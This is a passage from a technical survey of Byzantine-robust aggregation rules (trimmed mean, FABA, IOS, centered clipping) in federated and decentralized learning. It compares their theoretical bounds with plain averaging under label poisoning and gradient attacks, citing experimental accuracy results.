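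In the table, δₙ is the corrupted fraction of a neighborhood, counting the worker itself, and Rₙ is the number of honest workers in the neighborhood. b and h are the total weights of the corrupted and honest neighbors. w is the sum of the q largest weights the worker gives to its neighbors, where q is the number of neighbors it assumes are corrupted. The last column is for a neighborhood of ten with one corrupted worker, equal weights and many parameters.

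| Rule and source | Condition in every neighborhood | Bound on ρ | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean, Ye and colleagues | δₙ < 1/2 | (2δₙ/(1 − 2δₙ) + 4δₙ/(1 − δₙ)) · min{√D, √Rₙ} | 2.08 |
| Self-centered clipping, Ye and colleagues | suitable radius | 4√(bh) | 1.13 |
| IOS, Wu and colleagues | w < 1/3 | 12w/(1 − 3w) | 1.71 |
| IOS, Ye and colleagues | w < 1/3 | 15w/(1 − 3w) | 2.14 |

With equal weights, the condition for IOS requires that less than a third of each neighborhood be corrupted. Meeting this condition only makes the bound finite. Agreement requires much more, and none of the values in the last column comes close to guaranteeing it. On a fully connected network, Wu and colleagues' condition and constant for IOS guarantee agreement only if there are fewer than about √W/96 corrupted workers, so a guarantee against even one requires more than 9,000 workers. Under Peng and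 colleagues' weaker condition, the same constant guarantees agreement with up to about one corrupted worker in 53. IOS tolerated far more in experiments with 20 honest workers and links between 70% of all pairs, where it worked well against up to six corrupted workers.

Ye and colleagues rank IOS first, with a constant of only 0.11 in the example. That figure assumes the receiving worker has deleted every corrupted message. A corrupted worker can avoid deletion by sending a moderate value, so the figure is not a worst-case bound.

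The bound for clipping also depends on a radius that the worker cannot compute without knowing which neighbors are honest. A different radius gives a better bound. Let d be the largest distance from the worker's own model to an honest neighbor's. With τ = d, the worker shortens no honest difference, and corrupted neighbors shift the result by at most bd. Since d is at most 2Mₙ, ρ is at most 2b, or 0.2 in the example. If the worker knows only how many neighbors are honest, say r, it can instead set τ to the r-th smallest distance. By the same counting argument as for a server, ρ is then at most 2w, which is also 0.2 here.

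On a fully connected network with equal weights, this version of clipping leads to agreement whenever δ is below 1/3. Suppose any two honest models are at most d apart. The targets of any two honest workers differ by at most δd, and each worker misses its target by at most δd, so after one round any two honest models are at most 3δd apart.

The ranking in experiments depends on the attack. Wu and colleagues tested ten honest workers, each with data for one digit, and two corrupted workers on a network of two tightly linked groups. When the corrupted workers sent the honest average with its sign reversed, IOS and FABA reached 91.7% accuracy, the trimmed mean 72% and self-centered clipping 49%. When they instead hid false values within the normal spread, self-centered clipping reached 91%, IOS and FABA 83% and the trimmed mean 78%. Clipping used a fixed radius, so these results give little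 evidence of how it performs with a radius that adapts to the messages.

### One corrupted worker in ten can be one in three

The corrupted fraction of a neighborhood can be much higher than that of the whole network. Peng and colleagues use a "fan" network in which nine honest workers form a chain and a tenth, corrupted worker is linked to all of them. Only 10% of the network is corrupted, but the fraction is 1/4 in the neighborhoods of the seven inner workers, which have four members including the worker itself, and 1/3 in those of the two end workers, which have three. FABA's published proof requires a fraction below 1/3, so it does not cover the end workers.

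Suppose an end worker holds 0 and its honest neighbor holds 2.

- **FABA:** The corrupted worker sends −1.9. The average is 0.03 and the honest 2 is slightly farther from it than −1.9 is, so FABA deletes the 2. The output is −0.95, although the honest mean is 1.
- **Trimmed mean:** In the version that Ye and colleagues analyze, a worker trims only its neighbors' values and always keeps its own. An end worker has two neighbors and drops both values, so it trains alone, whatever the tenth worker sends.
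- **IOS:** With the weights described above, the end worker gives its own model 0.65, its honest neighbor 0.25 and the corrupted one 0.1. If the corrupted worker sends −1.2, IOS deletes the honest 2 and returns −0.16, while its target is 0.5.
- **Self-centered clipping:** With τ = 2 and the same weights, the output stays between 0.3 and 0.7 whatever the corrupted worker sends.

IOS meets its condition here because w is 0.25, but its published constant ρ is 12. Wu and colleagues' theorem would require ρ to be below 0.0025, because λ is only about 0.06 in this chain. Peng and colleagues' condition fails too, for every robust rule they consider.

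A corrupted worker's position can matter even more than the local fraction. If ten workers form a chain and one in the middle is corrupted, the honest workers on either side are connected only through it, so no aggregator can guarantee that the two sides agree.

### Which fraction FABA needs

Peng and colleagues call an aggregator *majority-dominant* if it returns exactly z whenever all the honest models in a neighborhood equal z and form a strict majority. They prove this for FABA, the trimmed mean and IOS. (For IOS, the corrupted messages must also have less than half the weight.)

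The proof for FABA uses the earlier argument about deletions, with the honest spread set to zero, so it only requires the local corrupted fraction to be below 1/2.

The paper's contraction constant for FABA requires the corrupted fraction δ to be below 1/3. The bound 2δ/(1 − 2δ) raises this limit to 1/2, including for neighborhoods with equal weights. Staying below either limit is not enough for the paper's training theorem, which also requires agreement.

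Clipping with a fixed radius above zero is neither majority-dominant nor ρ-robust, because a corrupted neighbor can still move the result when all the honest models are equal.

### When a weighted average does better

Majority dominance matters in a comparison with plain weighted averaging under label poisoning, where corrupted workers follow the procedure but train on false labels. Suppose a poisoned worker's gradient is at most a distance A from the honest average gradient. If the mixing weights are doubly stochastic over all workers, mixing does not change the average of all W models. Only the gradients change this average, and a fraction δ of them are off by at most A, so the resulting error is at most δA regardless of how the workers are linked. Peng and colleagues prove that the squared gradient that remains after long training is of order δ²A² on any connected network.

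Peng and colleagues prove a worst-case lower bound of order δ_max² · min{A², ξ²} for majority-dominant robust rules, where δ_max is the largest local fraction. They conclude that when workers hold very different data, which makes A and ξ similar in size, weighted averaging is better whenever δ is below δ_max, as it is on the fan network.

The lower bound does not prove this for the same network. In the proof's networks, all honest workers are linked to each other, so a local fraction cannot exceed the overall one. The end worker that trims away both its neighbors is more direct evidence, because it never receives the other workers' information, which weighted averaging would still give it.

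The experiments also support the conclusion when data are very uneven. Peng and colleagues trained a digit classifier on the fan network with one digit per worker, and the tenth worker replaced each label b with 9 − b. Weighted averaging beat all the robust rules they tested, including FABA, IOS and the trimmed mean. It also did best on the chain with a poisoned worker between the others, since that worker still passes information from one side to the other. When all workers had similar data, robust rules such as IOS did better than weighted averaging on the fan network.

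The advantage disappears if corrupted workers can send any model, because A then has no limit. In Wu and colleagues' test on two linked groups, two workers that added random noise to the honest average reduced the accuracy of weighted averaging from 92% to 16%, while FABA and IOS stayed at 92%.

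## Training experiments, and when plain averaging does better

Most experiments with the three rules use one server. The results depend heavily on the attack and on how much the workers' data differ. FABA and centered clipping did well in their first tests, where all workers held similar data. When workers hold very different data and the corrupted ones merely train on false labels, plain averaging often does better than all three rules.

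### FABA against random noise

In 2019 Xia and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits with 32 workers. Nine of them sent noise, with every entry a random number between −0.25 and 0.25. FABA reached 95.4% accuracy after one pass through the data and 97.4% after two, then fell to 95.3% by the tenth. Krum, the only other robust rule in the comparison, reached 68.1% after the first pass and 81.1% after the tenth.

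Much of this gap may come from the number of images used in each update rather than from corruption. Each worker used batches of four images. Krum returns a single worker's message, so each of its updates used four images, while FABA averaged 23 messages and used 92.

The noise was also easy to detect. In a network with 60,000 parameters, a message made of this noise has a length of about 35, probably far more than an honest gradient, and FABA works best against false messages that are far from the honest ones. Xia and colleagues don't report a run of plain averaging under the attack, so we can't tell how much damage the noise would have done without FABA.

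The experiments also used CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, with eight workers and the same share of them corrupted. FABA lagged attack-free training by one or two passes through the data and ended with almost the same accuracy.

### Clipping, trimming and momentum

Karimireddy and colleagues used harder attacks in 2021. They trained an image network on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers that held similar data and used batches of 32. In three attacks, five corrupted workers either flipped labels, reversed their gradients, or used "a little is enough", which hides a small shift within the normal spread of honest messages. In the fourth, inner-product manipulation, 11 corrupted workers sent a negative multiple of the honest mean to reverse the update.

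Without momentum, every robust rule tested, including centered clipping, lost a lot of accuracy to the "a little is enough" attack. Worker momentum generally helped all the rules, as the theory of time-coupled attacks predicts. Centered clipping did best in almost every run, ahead of the trimmed mean, and came very close to attack-free training against the two subtler attacks. The paper shows these results as curves, so exact margins are hard to state.

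The corrupted fractions were 20% and 44%, while the theorem in the same paper covers only 10%. Clipping's success at 44% is consistent with the calculation that covers every fraction below one half, but can't confirm it, because another attack might have succeeded.

In another test, sixteen workers, none of them corrupted, trained on handwritten digits, with each digit half as common as the one before. The coordinate-wise median and Krum reached only 75% accuracy because their models learned only the two most common digits, which together made up 75% of the data. The trimmed mean and centered clipping did not have this problem. But the trimmed mean becomes the median when it is set to tolerate the largest possible number of corrupted workers, so the problem could return at very cautious settings.

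### Six attacks, with similar and with different data

*An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023) compared eight robust rules, including the trimmed mean and centered clipping but not FABA. Five of the 20 workers were corrupted. The table below gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, where guessing gives 10%, for runs in which workers sent gradients without momentum. In the "different data" columns, the data was split so unevenly that some workers had no images of some classes.

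| Attack | Average, similar data | Trimmed mean, similar data | Clipping, similar data | Average, different data | Trimmed mean, different data | Clipping, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4 | 82.1 | 82.2 | 81.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 |
| Weak inner-product manipulation | 81.2 | 51.3 | 81.2 | 79.4 | 10.0 | 80.2 |
| Strong inner-product manipulation | 10.0 | 35.0 | 8.8 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
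| Reversed gradients | 57.6 | 68.5 | 15.8 | 26.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Flipped labels | 75.9 | 54.6 | 23.1 | 68.0 | 10.0 | 67.8 |
| "A little is enough" | 10.0 | 10.0 | 38.8 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Random noise | 10.0 | 16.3 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

In weak inner-product manipulation, the 5 corrupted workers out of 20 each send −0.5 times the honest mean ȳ. The plain average is then (15 − 5 × 0.5)/20 = 0.625 times ȳ, so the steps get shorter but keep their direction. In the strong version they each send −100 times ȳ, and the average becomes −24.25 times ȳ.

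The weak version does more damage to the trimmed mean than to the average. The server trims five values from each end and keeps ten. When honest gradients differ widely, all five false values may lie in the middle and be kept, along with five honest values. If those honest values average less than half of ȳ in that coordinate, the output has the wrong sign. This can easily happen when only a few workers have large gradients in a coordinate, because trimming removes those large values.

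The clipping results reflect the choice of radius more than the rule itself. In the matching tests on handwritten digits, clipping and plain averaging differed in accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points in ten of 14 cases. Clipping gives the plain average when it shortens no messages, so the radius was probably too large to affect most of them. Li and colleagues' rule limits each message to the median length of all messages so far, groups the messages by direction and averages the largest group. With similar data, it reached 81.3% accuracy against strong inner-product manipulation, compared with 8.8% for centered clipping.

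Some of the numbers also look unstable. With different data, clipping scored 53.4% without an attack and 80.2% under a weak one, and it is hard to see why an attack would raise the score by 27 points.

Variation among honest workers' messages also affects accuracy in these experiments. When workers took 50 training steps before sending their changes, the trimmed mean kept at least 61% accuracy against every attack on CIFAR-10 when workers had similar data. Li and colleagues suggest that honest messages vary less after several steps than single gradients do. Larger batches also made all the rules, even the plain average, more robust to the "a little is enough" attack.

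### Accuracy and thresholds

When workers held different data, the trimmed mean ended up no better than guessing under all six attacks, although only 25% of the workers were corrupted and its breakdown point is 1/2. This is possible because the breakdown point concerns the error relative to the spread among honest workers, and when that spread is large, even a small multiple of it can ruin training. By the general limit of 1/(2 + B²), no method can guarantee success with 25% of workers corrupted once B² reaches 2.

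A failed training run gives an upper limit on the fraction of corrupted workers that a rule can tolerate on that task, with those data and settings, but it does not show that the rule's error is unbounded.

A successful training run sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on how many corrupted workers a rule can tolerate. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) reports a test with ten workers, five of which had flipped labels. Krum reached 60.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 60.3% without an attack, but on handwritten digits the same attack cut its accuracy from 97.6% to 48.7%. No rule that uses only the workers' messages can have a guarantee when half the workers are corrupted.

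### Why false labels do limited damage

In Li and colleagues' tests with flipped labels, plain averaging beat the trimmed mean in all four combinations of task and data when workers sent single gradients, but in only one of the four when they took 50 steps first.

Flipping labels is a form of label poisoning, which Peng and colleagues also studied for training with a server. They give the example of a spam filter trained on a large organization's mail. If the system is secure, intruders may be unable to alter the training software, but they can still mark spam as legitimate mail.

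A false label can change a gradient only by a limited amount. Softmax regression, a simple classifier, computes a probability p_k for each class k. For an image with pixel values a, the gradient has one block per class, equal to (p_k − 1)·a for the labeled class and p_k·a for every other class. Changing the label adds the vector a to one block and subtracts it from another, so the gradient changes by exactly √2 times the length of a, whatever the current model is.

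For softmax regression, Peng and colleagues prove that A, the largest distance from a poisoned worker's exact gradient to the honest workers' average gradient, is bounded. A also stayed bounded in their neural network experiments.

### The guarantee for plain averaging

False labels also shift the plain average by at most δA when there is a server. With exact gradients, the squared gradient norm is therefore at most δ²A² in the long run.

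With noisy gradients and worker momentum, Peng and colleagues prove a bound of

15δ²A² + terms that shrink at least as fast as 1/√T

for every δ below 1. The server doesn't need to know the number of corrupted workers, a radius or a starting point. The bound for a robust rule has the same form, with ρξ in place of δA, but plain averaging avoids the factor of about R in the vanishing terms.

A finite bound does not guarantee a useful model. In the experiment with five poisoned workers out of ten, plain averaging fell from 98.4% to 36.7% on handwritten digits. The trimmed mean did no better, at 34.7%. (The server can't have trimmed five values from each end, since none would have been left.)

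### A lower bound for every method

Peng and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better than plain averaging when A is at most about as large as ξ. They consider any method whose result does not depend on which workers are the honest ones, which includes all three robust rules with momentum. Their proof again uses two situations:

1. Every example has one of two labels, and each label pulls the parameters in its own direction.
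2. In one situation, all honest workers have the first label and all corrupted ones the second.
3. In the other, some honest workers have the second label. The server sees the same collection of losses as before.
4. The true gradients in the two situations differ by δ · min{A, ξ} at every point, so at least one of them has half that length or more.

After averaging over the rounds, they conclude that the remaining squared gradient can be as large as δ² · min{A², ξ²}/8. (This construction needs δ to be at most 1/2. For larger fractions, honest workers can simply all agree on one label or the other, which gives an even higher bound.)

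If A equals ξ, plain averaging is optimal up to a constant, because the upper and lower bounds are both of order δ²ξ², with constants that differ by a factor of 120. Plain averaging is no longer optimal in this sense if A is much larger than ξ.

In the earlier example of eight workers with the loss x²/2 and two with the loss (x − 1)²/2, plain averaging ends at x = 0.2, which minimizes the average loss over all ten workers. The trimmed mean and FABA exclude the two unusual workers and end at 0.

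| Final x | Remaining gradient if the two unusual workers are corrupted | Remaining gradient if they are honest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (plain averaging) | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 0 (trimmed mean or FABA) | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.125 (best worst case) | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The robust rules are perfect in one situation, but plain averaging does better in the worst case. Averaging would lose this advantage if the corrupted workers could put their minimum at a million instead of 1.

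### How A compares with ξ

For softmax regression on images, Peng and colleagues prove the same form of upper limit for A and ξ, which depends on the number of classes and the average image. They also prove a lower limit for ξ when each honest worker holds a single class and no two share one. With ten classes, nine honest workers and similar images everywhere, these limits allow A to be up to about eight times ξ. In their measurements, A and ξ were close when each worker held one class.

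When honest workers have similar data, their gradients are close to each other, so ξ is small. A worker with false labels still computes a very different gradient, so A is much larger than ξ and a robust rule has a good chance of detecting the corrupted message.

The earlier example with nine honest workers, who each hold one digit, illustrates the opposite case. Suppose a corrupted tenth worker labels all its images as threes, so it sends the same message as the honest worker with the threes. A and M are both 0.94. The plain average gives the threes double weight and every other digit its normal share, so its error is 0.09. Clipping from a starting point of 0 with τ ≈ 1.28 shortens nothing and has the same error. FABA deletes the message of an honest worker with a different digit, and its error is 0.16. The trimmed mean removes every digit except the threes, and its error is 0.31.

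### The published comparison of errors

Peng and colleagues summarize their theory in a table of training errors when A is of the same order as ξ. The table below repeats their entries and adds the constants. The numbers are multiples of ξ² for exact gradients at δ = 0.1, with nine honest workers, many parameters and A = ξ.

| Aggregator | Published order of the error | From the paper's own constants | From the smallest proven constants |
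|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)² | 9δ²R/(1 − 2δ)² = 1.27 | δ/(1 − 2δ) = 0.125 |
| Centered clipping | δξ² | 24δ = 2.4 | 9δ² = 0.09 |
| FABA | δ²ξ²/(1 − 3δ)² | 4δ²/(1 − 3δ)² = 0.08 | 4δ²/(1 − 2δ)² = 0.06 |
| Plain average | δ²ξ² | δ² = 0.01 | δ² = 0.01 |

The published entry for the trimmed mean omits the factor min{D, R}, which follows from the paper's own lemma. This factor is 9 here and would be 900 with 900 honest workers. So Peng and colleagues' statement that the trimmed mean matches the lower bound for small δ holds only when the factor is small.

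The entries for clipping and FABA depend on particular proofs, and the last column uses the better constants 3δ and 2δ/(1 − 2δ) instead.

Plain averaging still has the smallest bound in the last column, but by a smaller margin. Its bound on squared error is 8 to 240 times smaller than those of the robust rules with the paper's constants, and 6 to 12.5 times smaller with the smallest proven constants. The margin also depends on A. At δ = 0.1, plain averaging loses its advantage over FABA when A exceeds 2.5ξ, over clipping when A exceeds 3ξ, and over the trimmed mean when A exceeds about 3.5ξ. The theory for softmax regression allows A to be as large as 8ξ, so it isn't enough to tell which side of these thresholds a given task falls on.

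### One poisoned worker in ten

Peng and colleagues tested all three rules with nine honest workers and one poisoned one. They trained softmax regression and a small network on handwritten digits, and a larger network on CIFAR-10. The poisoned worker either replaced each label b with 9 − b or used the label with the lowest probability under the current model.

- **Similar data:** The robust rules came close to attack-free training in most tests, although clipping did worse on CIFAR-10 when the false labels followed the model. Plain averaging was clearly behind in softmax regression but did well with the networks.
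- **Moderately different data:** FABA was among the best rules. On CIFAR-10 plain averaging kept up with it, while clipping and especially the trimmed mean fell behind.
- **One class per worker:** Plain averaging did best on every task. With the networks, clipping and FABA did worse and the trimmed mean failed.

In the one-class setting, no method could have matched attack-free training. Each of the ten workers holds a different one of the ten classes, so no honest worker has the poisoned worker's class. Even if the server excluded only the poisoned worker, the model would be trained without any images of that class and would get about a tenth of the test images wrong.

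Another experiment varied how unevenly the data was split between workers and what share of the poisoned worker's labels were false. Peng and colleagues control the split with an evenness parameter, and smaller values mean greater differences between workers. These are some of the accuracies, in percent, for the small network on handwritten digits.

| Evenness | False labels | Average | Clipping | FABA | Trimmed mean |
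|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 94.4 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 94.3 |
| 5 | 60% | 94.3 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 94.0 |
| 5 | 100% | 94.2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 93.7 |
| 0.05 | 0% | 94.7 | 93.2 | 89.8 | 87.6 |
| 0.05 | 60% | 94.2 | 92.5 | 85.7 | 84.9 |
| 0.05 | 100% | 85.7 | 89.5 | 93.8 | 81.1 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 94.6 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 80.1 |
| 0.01 | 60% | 93.6 | 90.4 | 86.0 | 77.1 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 72.6 |

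The rows with no false labels show how much accuracy each robust method loses relative to plain averaging when no worker is corrupted. With the most uneven data, clipping loses 3 percentage points, FABA 8 and the trimmed mean 14. *On the Tension Between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* analyzes this loss in theory and describes the question as almost unstudied.

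At an evenness of 0.05, FABA did better when all the labels were false than when 60% were. This is probably because a fully poisoned gradient is far enough from the average for FABA to delete it, while a partly poisoned one is close enough that FABA deletes an honest message instead. Moderately corrupted messages also do the most damage in FABA's worst-case analysis.

Plain averaging beat the three rules in 27 of the experiment's 36 combinations, and FABA was best in the other nine. The margins were at most a few tenths of a percentage point when the data were fairly even. FABA's large wins were at evenness 0.05 and 0.1 with all labels false, where it led by 8 and 11 points.

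Peng and colleagues repeated the network tests with two and three poisoned workers out of ten. Accuracy fell for all the methods, and plain averaging generally remained best when each worker had data from only one class. The largest fraction tested, 30%, is below the threshold of 1/3 in their proof for FABA, so these tests can't show whether anything changes at that threshold.

### Attackers who choose their false labels

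*Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) found that poisoned data had a negligible effect on federated learning among a small number of organizations. Peng and colleagues see this result as support for plain averaging, but note that the paper assumes very few poisoned workers, for example fewer than one in a thousand.

The attacks in both studies may also be weaker than they could be. In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025), the attacker picks the label changes that do the most harm to plain averaging. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the damage came close to that of "a little is enough", which alters gradients directly. Random label changes did consistently less damage. The chosen changes also did damage when the server used the trimmed mean or the median. The bound δA still applies to plain averaging under this attack, but an attacker who chooses labels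 well can push the error in a harmful direction round after round.
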